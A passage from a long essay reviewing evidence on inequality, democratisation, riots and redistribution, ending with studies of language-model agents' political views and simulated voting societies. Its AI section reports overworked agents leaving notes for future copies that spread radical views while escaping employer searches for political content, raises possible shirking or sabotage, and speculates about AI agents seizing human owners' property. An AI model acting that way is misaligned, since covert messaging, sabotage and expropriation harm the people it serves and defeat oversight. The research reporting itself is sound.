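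None of these studies can show whether majorities get what they want. *Democratic redistribution and rule of the majority* points out that the person with the median income need not have the median opinion about redistribution. Opinions can also depend on religion, hopes of becoming rich and mistaken beliefs about inequality. If a country redistributes little, its government may be ignoring the poor majority, or that majority may not want more redistribution.

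Economists have also tested the theory indirectly, by checking whether unequal democracies grow more slowly. They should if inequality makes voters choose high taxes and high taxes discourage investment. According to Karabarbounis, Roberto Perotti found in 1996 that unequal countries did grow more slowly, but not because they redistributed more. *Income Inequality and Economic Growth* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies published up to 2025, notes that two earlier meta-analyses found that inequality harms growth more in developing countries. Both also found publication bias, meaning that some kinds of result were more likely to be published than others. Even a reliable link between inequality and growth would be weak evidence about voting, because inequality could slow growth in other ways, for example by leaving poor people unable to borrow for education.

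### What happens to taxes after democratisation

The models also predict that taxes will rise when poorer people get the vote. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this with data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010, though they had tax figures for fewer of them. They compared countries that became or stopped being democratic with countries that did not change. This removes permanent differences between countries, such as geography or a long tradition of strong government, that could affect both democracy and taxes.

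Taxes change slowly, so the calculation also includes each country's tax share of GDP five years earlier. In one of the main estimates, democracy raises that share by 11.7 percent after five years, and 27 percent of any change carries over into the next five-year period. The long-run effect is therefore

11.7 / (1 − 0.27) = 16 percent.

This increase is a percentage of the existing tax share, so a country that collected 16 percent of GDP in taxes would eventually collect about 18.6 percent. Other methods gave long-run increases of 15 to 26 percent, though one estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The tax share peaked about 15 years after democratisation and showed no visible upward trend before democratisation.

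The change is in the direction the voting models predict, but it is smaller than the simplest ones predict. In the running example, owners who paid nothing before democracy paid 44 percent of their income afterwards. Real dictatorships already tax people, and democracies may limit taxes for fear of coups or capital flight. The extra revenue also may not come from the rich. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen on ten Western countries between 1860 and 1938, which found that wider suffrage went with lower direct taxes, such as those on income, and higher indirect taxes, such as those on goods.

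The effect on inequality is much less clear. In one estimate, democracy lowered the after-tax Gini by 2 points in the short run and 3.1 in the long run, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. Results for pre-tax income were similar, with a statistically significant fall in only some versions of the analysis. Inequality data are poor, so a real but modest effect could be hard to detect.

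Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest reasons why democracy might raise taxes without making incomes more equal. It can open skilled jobs and business opportunities to people the old regime excluded, and some of them then become much richer than others. In South Africa, inequality rose after apartheid ended. Powerful owners can also offset their loss of voting power through lobbying, control of local police or influence over parties. Consistent with this, inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where land ownership was very unequal. For a country with land as concentrated as Myanmar's, the estimated increase in the after-tax Gini is 0.7 to 2.4 points.

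These are correlations, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress. An economic crisis might both bring down a dictator and force the next government to raise taxes, and the increase would then look like an effect of democracy.

### War and taxes on the rich

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage doubt that democracy made governments tax the rich. Their papers, as summarised by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that universal suffrage had no effect on the top 1 percent's share of income in 13 rich countries between 1916 and 2000. They also did not find that democracies had more progressive taxes or taxed capital more heavily. Scheve and Stasavage give more weight to warfare, and in their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich* they argue that mass conscription changed what people thought was fair. If poor men had to risk their lives, it seemed right that rich men should at least pay.

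Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of war on total tax revenue in their data. This is only weak evidence against Scheve and Stasavage, because the data start in 1960, after the two world wars, and don't measure how much the rich paid. If Scheve and Stasavage's fairness argument is right, whether a poor majority gets high taxes on the rich depends less on its number of votes than on whether it has made a sacrifice that the rich have not.

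### Counting the transitions that the poor forced

According to the revolt models, rulers grant democracy because they fear the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson's book illustrates this with case studies but has no systematic statistical test. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), Haggard and Kaufman looked for the mechanism directly by reading the history of every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 in two standard datasets. They asked whether the poor or their representatives had mobilised over inequality, and whether the rising cost of repression seemed to have made the rulers give way.

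Both conditions held in 55 percent of the transitions in one dataset and 58 percent in the other. South Korea and Poland counted as cases of distributive conflict, and Chile and Hungary did not. Haggard and Kaufman deliberately favored the theory by including ethnic and regional conflicts over inequality and movements that also had other grievances. In the remaining cases, foreign governments applied pressure, members of the elite fell out with each other, or rulers accepted democracy because they expected to keep control under it.

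The models also predict that elites in very unequal countries will use force rather than concede. Yet nearly 30 percent of transitions happened in the most unequal third of developing countries, and the poor played a part in most of those transitions. The table shows the share of transitions that involved distributive conflict.

| Measure of inequality | Most unequal third of countries | Middle third |
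|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of manufacturing income | 57% | 67% |
| Gini coefficient | 75% | 53% |
| Concentration of land | 60% | 69% |

Conflict was more common in the most unequal countries when inequality was measured by the Gini coefficient, but more common in countries with mid-range inequality on the other two measures.

A count like this can understate the influence of the poor, because rulers who expect unrest may concede before anyone protests. Haggard and Kaufman left out such potential threats unless there had been recent mass protest. This was reasonable, because the poor are a potential threat almost everywhere, and including every such threat would make almost every transition fit the theory. The count also covers only transitions, so it cannot show how often the poor mobilised and the rulers crushed them.

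Coups by the rich against redistribution were rarer still. Fewer than a third of the collapses of democracy came from conflict between elites and the poor. More often, one part of the military overthrew the government, and in several cases the new strongman promised more redistribution. In *Dictators and Democrats*, Haggard and Kaufman later extended the work to 78 transitions and 25 collapses and again found that inequality played a limited role.

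More conventional statistics don't settle the matter. Haggard and Kaufman's later review, *Democratization During the Third Wave* (2016), reports that Boix found some evidence that inequality hinders democratisation, while several other researchers found no significant relationship. Christian Houle found that inequality did not predict transitions to democracy but did predict its collapse. Using worldwide data from 1970 to 1999, Aleman and Yang conclude that transitions depend mainly on how well the opposition mobilises and only secondarily on how equal the country is. Researchers also disagree about which events count as transitions. Of the 65 transitions in one of Haggard and Kaufman's datasets, only 55 percent appear in the other.

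### Fear of the state instead of the poor

Ansell and Samuels think the revolt models have the wrong people being afraid. In their theory, merchants, manufacturers and professionals who are growing rich under a dictatorship worry that its rulers will take their money, and they want democracy as protection. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, model a landed elite that taxes this rising group for its own benefit. The group rebels if

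p × (gain from democracy) > cost of rebelling,

where p is its chance of winning.

Suppose the group earns 100 and the rulers take 30. In a democracy it controlled, the group would pay 20 in tax and get public services worth 15, leaving it with 95 instead of 70. If a rebellion has a 40 percent chance of winning, the expected gain is 0.4 × 25 = 10, so a rebellion that costs 12 isn't worthwhile. If industry then grows until the group earns 200, the gain from democracy doubles to 50. The group's wealth also makes it stronger, so suppose its chance of winning rises to 50 percent. The expected gain is now 25, and the rulers may prefer to share power peacefully.

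In this account, income inequality makes democracy more likely, because it rises when a new middle class pulls away from the poor. Ansell and Samuels compare Britain in 1867, which had a Gini of 51, with China in 1880, where nearly everyone was equally poor and the Gini was 24. Only Britain extended the vote that century. Unequal land ownership should make democracy less likely, because it makes the old elite richer and gives it more to lose.

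The data broadly support both predictions. In a sample from 1850 to 1993, a dictatorship near the top of the range of income inequality was four to six times as likely to become democratic in a given year as one near the bottom. For land inequality, a dictatorship near the bottom of the range was eight to twelve times as likely to become democratic as one near the top. Ansell and Samuels found no good evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democracy is most likely at middling levels of inequality. Their book chapter *Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization* also reports these opposite effects of income and land inequality in data going back to 1820.

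The evidence is weaker for changes within a country. When Ansell and Samuels controlled for permanent differences between countries and for anything that affected all countries in the same year, neither effect was statistically significant in their main test, which also lost about a third of its observations. The historical data are also sparse, and Ansell and Samuels filled gaps by drawing straight lines between known values. Nor can we tell from a high Gini who the rich are. They could be a rising class of manufacturers, as the theory requires, or a dictator's friends with government monopolies, who would have every reason to oppose democracy.

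The land result fits both theories, since landowners who fear poor voters and landowners who want to keep taxing manufacturers would both resist democracy. The theories differ more about owners of newer wealth. In Boix's theory, these owners accept democracy when they can move their money out of voters' reach. Ansell and Samuels argue that they may demand democracy even when they can't, because they expect a majority to take less from them than a dictator would.

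## Natural experiments on unrest and political reform

Comparisons between countries can't easily show whether fear of the poor makes rulers share power, because unrest and reform may have the same causes. A recession can cause protests and also leave a government too weak to resist its critics within the elite. Reform can also cause unrest, if people protest more once they expect the government to give way. Researchers have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to politics, such as a drought or the layout of the roads, exposed some places to more unrest than others. Statisticians call the drought or the road layout an instrument, and it gives a reliable answer only if it affects reform solely through unrest.

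### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote, and in many constituencies a large landowner effectively chose the members of Parliament. The Reform Act gave seats to the growing industrial cities and extended the vote to more property holders, raising the electorate to between 4 and 6 percent of the population. The House of Commons approved the bill in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. The general election that followed was close to a referendum on the bill, with the Whigs and a few Radicals in favour and most Tories against. The reformers' average share of the seats in English constituencies rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

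Between the two elections, landless farm labourers rioted across much of southern and eastern England. They burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The riots began in Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, in August 1830 and spread along the main roads as labourers saw or heard about riots nearby.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots were within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Labourers might have rioted more in places that already favoured reform, or in places that opposed it, so Aidt and Franck used travel time on foot from Sevenoaks as an instrument. With other characteristics held constant, each extra day's walk reduced the number of nearby riots by about 1.03 and the reformers' share of seats by 2.6 percentage points.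 If distance affected the reformers' share only through the riots, each riot raised that share by 2.6 / 1.03, or about 2.5 points.

They also used two simpler methods. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which gives the following average effects:

| Method | Effect on the reformers' share of seats |
|---|---|
| Regression that controls for past voting, patronage, jobs and population | 4.5 points |
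| Matching constituencies that had riots with similar ones that had one or none | About 10 points |
| Travel time from Sevenoaks as an instrument | 24 points |

The actual rise was 13.7 points, so the last estimate implies that the reformers would have lost about 10 points without the riots. Aidt and Franck suggest that the regression's figure is too low, either because the riots happened to be concentrated around places that favoured the Tories or because a count of riots measures the threat imprecisely. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues instead that the gap between the methods is an artefact of Aidt and Franck's assumptions that riots affected all places equally and that each additional riot had the same effect. Saiegh concludes that the historical evidence doesn't show that the riots got the bill passed, or that voters backed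 the Whigs because they feared a revolution.

The disagreement matters because, without the riots, the reformers would still have won about 52 percent of English seats on the lowest estimate of the riots' effect, but less than half on the other two. It is more likely that the riots had some effect. They were not associated with the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831. This suggests that voters reacted to violence they had seen or heard about locally, not that riots broke out where the Whigs were already gaining.

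Even if fear of revolution helped the reformers, the rioters did not get the vote. Aidt and Franck think that voters wanted to satisfy middle-class critics who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. This is Macaulay's tactic of giving the vote to safe people to keep out the rest, whereas in the basic revolt model the people who threaten the rich get the vote themselves. The Whig leaders had also wanted a limited reform long before the riots. They agreed with the Tories that the government should protect private property and put down unrest by force, and a Whig government suppressed the rioters. Aidt and Franck claim only that the threat helped the bill clear one of five hurdles, and that without the riots Parliament would still have been reformed, but later.

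### Foreign revolutions and African droughts

On 21 March 1848, after crowds had fought troops in Vienna from 13 to 15 March and in Berlin on 18 and 19 March, the Danish king offered a liberal constitution to the people gathering outside his palace. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) tested whether such a response was typical, using two samples of European countries from 1820 to 1938. Rulers and their opponents can learn from a revolution abroad that a revolt can succeed, but problems in their own country usually didn't cause that revolution.

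Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that a revolution in Europe raised the odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries by 75 percent. For example, a country with a 4 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year would instead have a 6.8 percent chance. The link was stronger for countries that were close to the revolution or shared a language with the country where it happened.

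That pattern fits fear of revolution, but it also fits imitation, because people who share a language can read each other's pamphlets. A bad harvest might also cause a revolution in one country and a peaceful reform next door. Congleton objects that European governments generally adopted liberal reforms through existing constitutional procedures, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. These points are compatible with the estimate, since an event that raises a chance from 4 to 6.8 percent usually has no visible result, but they do suggest that the threat of revolution was only one of several causes. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to wider suffrage.

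Droughts are a better source of chance variation because no government or opposition causes them. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, found that democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa improved after rainfall shocks that hurt the economy. A temporary 1 percent fall in income raised a country's democracy score by 0.9 percentage points. The result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that recessions make revolt more likely, but doesn't show that anyone revolted or threatened to.

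Aidt and Leon (2016), in *The Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used drought as an instrument for riots. Drought can push hungry people into crowded cities, and people who earn little give up less income by protesting. In data for 1990 to 2007, the riots that drought caused raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. They found that the change was often a concession to the rioters, and that fairly low-level violence was enough to bring it about.

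The weakness of this evidence is that drought could affect politics without causing a riot. For instance, a government that loses tax revenue may need foreign aid, and donors may ask for elections in return. The results also concern the short run, whereas the commitment story requires a concession that lasts after the drought and unrest end.

### Russian peasants who rebelled often

Many theories predict that unrest leads to reform, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite that faces a frequent threat of revolt makes payments to the poor instead of giving them the vote. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, using Russia's zemstvo assemblies. Tsar Alexander II created these elected local bodies in 1864, and they could levy taxes and fund schools and health care. Officials in St Petersburg decided how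 many seats landowning nobles, urban property owners and peasants got in each of 365 districts. Peasants got 41 percent of the seats on average, but their share ranged from 15 to 69 percent.

Dower and colleagues measured the threat by the fraction of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a district had any recorded peasant unrest. They compared a quiet district, at the 25th percentile, with a restless one, at the 75th. In a simple regression, the peasants' share of seats was about one percentage point lower in the restless district. The researchers also used the share of serfs in the population as an instrument for unrest. Serfs, who were peasants bound to a noble's estate, rebelled more than other peasants, and their numbers depended partly on land grants that earlier rulers had made to nobles. With this instrument, the difference was much larger, with peasants holding an estimated 48.3 percent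 of seats in the quiet district and 38.5 percent in the restless one.

Errors in the historical records of unrest could explain the tenfold increase in the estimate, since they would hide much of the effect in a simple regression. Another possible explanation is that serfdom affected the seats directly, for example because officials thought former serfs unfit to govern. But controlling for the number of village schools, a rough measure of peasants' education, made little difference. Religiously mixed districts also had more unrest, partly because the state relied on religious leaders to keep order, which worked badly where faiths competed. When Dower and colleagues used religious division as the instrument, they got a similar though less certain result. Since the two instruments are almost uncorrelated, the same flaw is less likely to explain both results.

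Individual districts show the same pattern. In Solikamskii, which had a history of large peasant revolts, the government gave the landed nobles more seats than there were eligible nobles. In two largely peaceful districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, it let the peasants dominate.

This fits the prediction, but a second test contradicts the reason behind it. If restless peasants got fewer seats because they could extract payments anyway, unrest should have brought them more public spending, especially in districts without an assembly. Dower and colleagues tested this by counting the rural schools that opened between 1860 and 1880, which averaged 0.27 per thousand rural people. Two more years of unrest, out of thirteen, were associated with about 0.03 fewer new schools per thousand people in districts with an assembly and about 0.14 fewer in districts without one. Peasants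 who rebelled often seem to have received both fewer seats and fewer schools. Schools are only one kind of spending, but the school result is the opposite of what the commitment story requires.

Dower and colleagues suggest that officials may have feared giving rebels access to government institutions. The central state also paid most of the cost of sending troops, so it may have given local nobles more power in restless districts to encourage them to keep order themselves. Both explanations seem more plausible than the idea that the tsar withheld seats because he was already committed to paying the peasants. The seats were not a very firm commitment either, since the government reduced the peasants' share in 1890.

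The Russian and British results may differ because unrest was more persistent in Russia. Some Russian districts had unrest in most years, whereas the Swing riots were a sudden outbreak and African droughts pass. Rulers may grant political rights in response to an occasional threat but tighten control in response to a chronic one. The studies also measure different things. Dower and colleagues explain how a government divided up seats after it had decided to create assemblies. The historian V. V. Garmiza, whom they cite, thought a revolutionary situation in the country was the decisive reason for that decision. Unrest across Russia may therefore have helped peasants get assemblies, while unrest in their own district cost them seats.

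### A concession that led to revolt

Alexander II hoped that freeing the serfs would prevent a revolt. In 1856 he warned Moscow's nobles that if the state did not abolish serfdom, the serfs would eventually do it themselves. His 1861 decree freed the serfs but generally made them pay for land.

*Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2013) compares serfs with peasants on land owned by the state or the royal family, whom the emancipation decree didn't directly affect. A bad harvest or closer police attention should have changed the figures for both groups. But in 1861 and 1862, refusals to work, pay rent or accept the new terms rose by 719 percent among the former serfs and changed little among the other peasants. Theft and violence also increased more among the former serfs. The government used more than eighty regiments to restore order, and refusals then fell to slightly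 below their earlier level.

Finkel and colleagues found a similar but smaller pattern when they counted only events from an archive made up mainly of secret police reports. This check matters because government officials appointed to settle disputes between landlords and former serfs might have reported more of the serfs' protests.

Of the serfs' 386 protests over liberation, 349 were about its terms. Landlords drafted the agreements that divided the land, and many kept the best of it. The government chose mediators to check these agreements, but more than a quarter of the mediators quit between 1861 and 1863, often because of pressure from landowners. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, himself a mediator, wrote that the nobles wanted to thrash him and take him to court. Protests over liberation were more common where the soil was fertile and more was at stake. Many peasants also believed that the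 tsar would soon issue a second, genuine decree.

The standard revolt models leave out this kind of disappointment because they treat the elite as a single player that knows what it is offering. In Russia, the tsar made the promise and the nobles carried it out. Finkel and Gehlbach's *The Tocqueville Paradox* models this kind of reform, with people judging what they receive against what they were promised. Suppose local landlords hand over 60 percent of what the ruler promises. A family promised 10 acres gets 6 and feels cheated of 4, while a family promised 20 gets 12 and feels cheated of 8. The larger promise leaves the family better off but also angrier, so it can raise the risk of revolt.

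Finkel and Gehlbach, in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, find similar reactions elsewhere. Unrest in the French countryside increased after revolutionaries abolished feudalism. When the Ottoman Empire stopped using private tax collectors, disturbances broke out among the people who stood to benefit from the change.

### From votes to property

These studies provide much more evidence on political rights than on property. Landowners who accept a wider franchise keep their land and may be able to influence the new voters, so a threat strong enough to make them extend the vote may be too weak to make them give up land. The Reform Act's supporters expected it to make property safer. Aidt and Franck say the Act arguably led to the income tax of 1842 and the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the grain tariffs that benefited landowners. Those measures cost some owners money but did not take their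 estates. Similarly, the zemstvo assemblies taxed nobles more heavily where peasants had more seats.

Russia offers one fairly direct case of a threat changing the terms on which owners gave up land. In 1863 Polish rebels promised free land to peasants in neighbouring Lithuania, Belarus and part of Ukraine. Finkel and colleagues report that the tsar's government responded by cutting the price peasants there had to pay by 20 percent and increasing their allotments by 18 to 24 percent. Many of the landlords were Polish Catholics, whom the government had reason to distrust, so it could satisfy the peasants largely at its opponents' expense. Landlords in the Russian heartland, whose support the government needed, kept their better terms, even though their former serfs had also revolted.

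Disappointing people is probably at least as dangerous with land as with votes, because families can easily see how much land they have received. After the Second World War, Italy promised peasant cooperatives access to uncultivated land. Opponents within the government then put peasants' representatives in the minority on the local commissions that handled the requests. The commissions refused most of the requests, and in 1949 peasants occupied more land than they had occupied before the reform.

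## Surveys and experiments on attitudes to redistribution

Few people know where their income stands in the national distribution, though the voting models assume that they do. A mistaken belief can more than halve the tax that a poor majority wants. In the running example, a poor voter with an income of $20,000 wants a 44 percent tax because average income is $36,000. If the voter wrongly believed that the average was $25,000, they would want a tax of 1 − 20/25, or 20 percent.

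### What people believe about their rank

*Misperceiving Inequality* (Gimpelson and Treisman 2018) used several large cross-national surveys and found that ordinary people had little idea how unequal their country was, how inequality was changing or where they themselves stood. Demand for redistribution and reported conflict between rich and poor both rose with perceived rather than actual inequality. This may help explain the weak results of the cross-country tests, which measured actual inequality. The correlations don't establish that perceptions cause these attitudes, because people who already resent the rich may be readier to believe that inequality is high.

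Researchers can get around that problem by correcting some people's beliefs and comparing their views with everyone else's. Cruces, Perez Truglia and Tetaz (2011), in *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution*, found that people who had overestimated their income rank wanted more redistribution once they learned their true rank. They suggest that such errors help explain why modern democracies redistribute fairly little.

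Most people in Sweden think they are poorer, relative to others, than they are. Karadja, Möllerström and Seim (2017), in *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?*, told some of them their true position, and those who learned they were richer than they had thought wanted less redistribution. Better information would thus help the rich in countries where most people underestimate their position, but hurt them where most people overestimate it.

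Both results fit the models' self-interested voter, though the Swedish one fits only partly. The change came from people who were already right of centre, saw taxes as harmful to the economy and believed that effort rather than luck brings success. If only self-interest mattered, left-of-centre Swedes who received the same good news should have changed their minds too. The effects can also be small, as in a cross-country experiment by the economist Elisabeth Bublitz, where correcting people's beliefs only slightly reduced demand for redistribution in Germany and Russia.

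Income may affect attitudes to redistribution separately from rank. In *Rank vs Income*, Moene, Barth and Finseraas use American and Norwegian data to confirm that the rich want less redistribution than the poor. They also find that people want less of it when their income rises but their rank stays the same. In the simplest voting models, doubling everyone's income doesn't change the tax rate each voter prefers, because that rate depends only on income ratios. If people do want less redistribution as they grow richer, economic growth protects owners even when inequality persists. Owners would lose this protection in a Malthusian economy, where the majority's income never rises far above subsistence.

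### Earned and unearned income

Surveys can't easily separate selfishness from a sense of fairness, since a poor person who wants high taxes may have both motives. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, tried to separate them in a laboratory, where large groups of subjects chose how much income to redistribute. The researchers varied whether people had earned their unequal incomes or received them arbitrarily, how much the tax cost the person choosing it, and how much money it wasted. Sometimes subjects chose before they knew their own income, so they might also want redistribution as insurance against a low one, and sometimes the tax didn't affect the person choosing it.

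If a subject sets a tax of 40 percent for strangers but only 25 percent when they are one of the high earners who must pay it, the 15-point difference measures self-interest. The 40 percent measures a concern for other people that the standard voting models leave out.

Subjects redistributed less when people had earned their incomes. This is unfavourable to rentiers, who receive dividends whether or not they work. It also suggests that owners would benefit from persuading others that their wealth is a reward for past effort, as the right-of-centre Swedes seem to believe.

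### Shares for Israeli voters

Some writers on AI propose giving AI systems a stake in the economy to give them a reason to protect it. The best direct test of whether a stake changes people's politics is an experiment about peace. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen Israelis financial assets before the March 2015 election and afterwards asked how they had voted.

In a 2018 draft, Jha and Shayo report recruiting 1,681 Jewish Israeli voters from an internet panel. They excluded people who skipped a survey or gave careless answers, and randomly assigned the remaining 1,345. The control group had 309 people. Another 414 were offered assets that tracked Israeli share prices, 416 were offered assets that tracked Palestinian share prices, and 206 were offered vouchers to invest. Each portfolio was worth about $50 or $100. Participants could trade up to a tenth of their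 holdings each week and lost that tenth if they entered no decision, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

The researchers asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys so that participants wouldn't guess the study's purpose and give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This seems to have worked. When asked what the researchers could learn from the study, one participant mentioned the election and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

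The Israeli right, which is more sceptical of peace negotiations, won 36 percent of the control group's votes, and the assets reduced that share by 4 to 5 percentage points. The parties that favoured restarting negotiations won 25 percent in the control group and gained 4 to 6 points. On a scale where the right is 0, the centre 0.5 and the left 1, the offer of assets moved the average vote 0.052 to the left. Of the 1,036 people offered assets, 840 (81 percent) accepted, so the effect on those who did was about 0.052 / 0.81 = 0.064.

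Participants seem to have changed their minds about the conflict rather than voted to protect their shares, though progress towards peace tends to raise share prices. The researchers had closed about a third of the portfolios the weekend before the election, and those participants' votes moved at least as much as the others'. Assets worth $50 also had almost as much effect as assets worth $100. Participants became more willing to accept a Palestinian state and specific concessions, and they expected a peace agreement to do more for Israel's economy. Their voting intentions still differed from the control group's a year later.

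Owning shares seems to have raised people's estimate of μ, the fraction of output that a conflict destroys in the revolt models. The effect was larger among people who had not traded shares in the previous six months, who presumably had more to learn. It was weak among religious voters and absent among settlers in the West Bank and voters in the Jerusalem region, so economic arguments apparently persuaded few people whose vote depended on faith or territory.

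The evidence on property itself is weaker. When the researchers asked about inequality, the state's responsibility for the poor, privatisation and taxes on stock-market gains, participants who received assets had moved only slightly to the right, if at all. A $100 stake could hardly have moved them further through self-interest. In the running example, a poor voter gains $3,556 a year from the majority's favourite tax, and would need to own a lot of shares before a fall in their price cost more than that. Jha and Shayo note that larger holdings might create a direct incentive that the holdings in their experiment did not.

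The participants weren't a propertyless majority, either, since more than a third had traded shares in the six months before the experiment. If the assets worked mainly by teaching people about the economy, they might have little effect on AI agents that already know a lot about finance. To influence such agents, the holdings would probably have to be large enough to matter to them.

### Views that AI models express

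*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and language models divide resources. In one problem, only one division made everyone equally well off. People chose it in 32.6 percent of their answers, more often than any other division. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. The models preferred efficient divisions and still ignored the equal one when the researchers made the alternatives much more unequal.

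Voters who care about efficiency should dislike wasteful taxes, so a concern for efficiency might limit taxes on human owners. It wouldn't necessarily protect their property, because a land tax wastes little, and an AI majority might think it efficient to take an estate that its owner leaves empty.

AI models' views can also shift with the work they do. In early 2026, Imas, Hall and Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro for *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had it summarise a technical document. A manager quickly accepted the work of half the agents and made the others revise adequate work five or six times, telling them only that it still didn't fully meet the rubric.

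The researchers independently varied three other conditions. Each agent learned one of four things about pay: that everyone had received the same amount, that it had depended on performance, that it had depended on a coin flip, or that it had favoured a system operated by a human. Managers were respectful or curt. Half the agents also read that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards every agent rated political statements from 1 to 7.

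Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the system's legitimacy, with the largest change in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was only about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. For Claude, this was still a fairly large difference statistically, at 0.6 of a standard deviation, because answers within each group varied little. Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

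Unequal pay made little difference, even when a coin flip decided it. The laboratory subjects, by contrast, cared whether income was earned. This may be because credits mean little to an agent whose session is about to end. If so, the result is a poor guide to agents that need income to keep running.

The changes could outlast a session. In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. New agents that read notes from overworked agents expressed more radical views, even though their own work was light. The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so an employer who searched them for political content would have found little.

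A reader of the post objected that human class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependence, which these models don't have. On this view, the models were continuing a familiar story about a frustrated worker. Imas and colleagues largely accept that the agents were playing a role, and add that some showed signs of knowing they were in an experiment. They reply that a role can still affect decisions if the agent is approving insurance claims or choosing job applicants. That is plausible, but they measured only what agents wrote, and left for later research whether such agents shirk or sabotage their work.

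### Simulated societies that vote

Other experiments let agents vote on rules that apply to them. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to simulate a society of workers. Workers choose their hours, pay income tax and receive equal shares of the revenue. At the end of each tax year they elect a planner, who sets the tax rates.

In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. Equal payments didn't prevent this, because the planner could still choose rates that suited the majority. Among 100 workers, no such stable majority formed. The planner changed almost every year, and total welfare rose or fell with each new tax schedule. This resembles the endless cycling that can occur when people vote on several issues at once. The larger society may also support Madison's hope that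 a majority is harder to hold together in a big republic, though the two runs also differed in ways other than size.

Agents may be better at voting for redistribution than at enforcing cooperation. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B play a game in which each receives 10 tokens a round and can put some into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among the six. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.5 tokens but returns only 0.25 to the contributor, so each player earns more by contributing nothing.

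When the agents wrote their own rules, they proposed minimum contributions, small penalties and redistribution schemes. In 30 runs of this and two other games, they never proposed that players pay to punish free riders. An automated search for good rules found some that included such punishment, and groups under those rules did better in this game. A poor majority that won't punish free riders would also find it harder to organise a revolt, although six agents playing one game are weak evidence for that.

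*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studied five agents that shared a fishery, wrote laws as short computer programs and voted on them. Self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to keep all five alive. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, and then voted them down. In the earlier example, a revolt left each AI agent with $947, less than its running costs, so those agents would also have had to decide which of them would shut down.

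### From answers to conduct

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which models voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda, unlike their questionnaire answers. It also cites a finding that when the instructions assign a model a persona, the persona determines its political answers. In the tax elections above, Karten and colleagues gave each worker a persona, such as an entrepreneur who regards higher taxes as a punishment for success. The votes may therefore show what the model expects such a person to want, rather than what AI agents would want for themselves.

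An agent's behaviour can also depend on the other agents in its society. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated societies for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Four used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed them. Agents could vote to reallocate shared resources, with 70 percent approval required. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the death of the whole population. Models behaved differently in the mixed society than in the single-model ones, a difference that a survey of one model in isolation would have missed.

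Money in a simulation may not motivate agents the way it motivates people. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) gave a cash grant to 20 of 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese town. Thirteen days later the recipients still held 96.7 percent of it, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. When tourism boomed, business revenue more than quadrupled but wages hardly changed. Replacing the language model changed every measured outcome. Results also depended on the length of the run, since the ranking of agents by wealth seemed almost fixed after two weeks but had changed considerably after 26.

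People, too, can express views about property without acting on them. A survey respondent can favour higher taxes without having to pay them, and a labourer who curses the landlord may stay at home when the riot starts. An agent that praises unions after a dull task might likewise never join one. It is more dangerous for owners to rely on moderate views that an agent expresses while it has nothing to gain, because the agent could act differently once it has running costs to meet, a lasting memory and a chance to take somebody's property.

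## Worldwide data on land reform since 1900

Land reform provides the largest body of evidence on what happens when many poor people want property that a few rich people own. Unlike an income tax, land reform takes the asset itself and usually gives it to people with little or no land. Owners can't move land abroad, so they have to fight, bargain or give it up.

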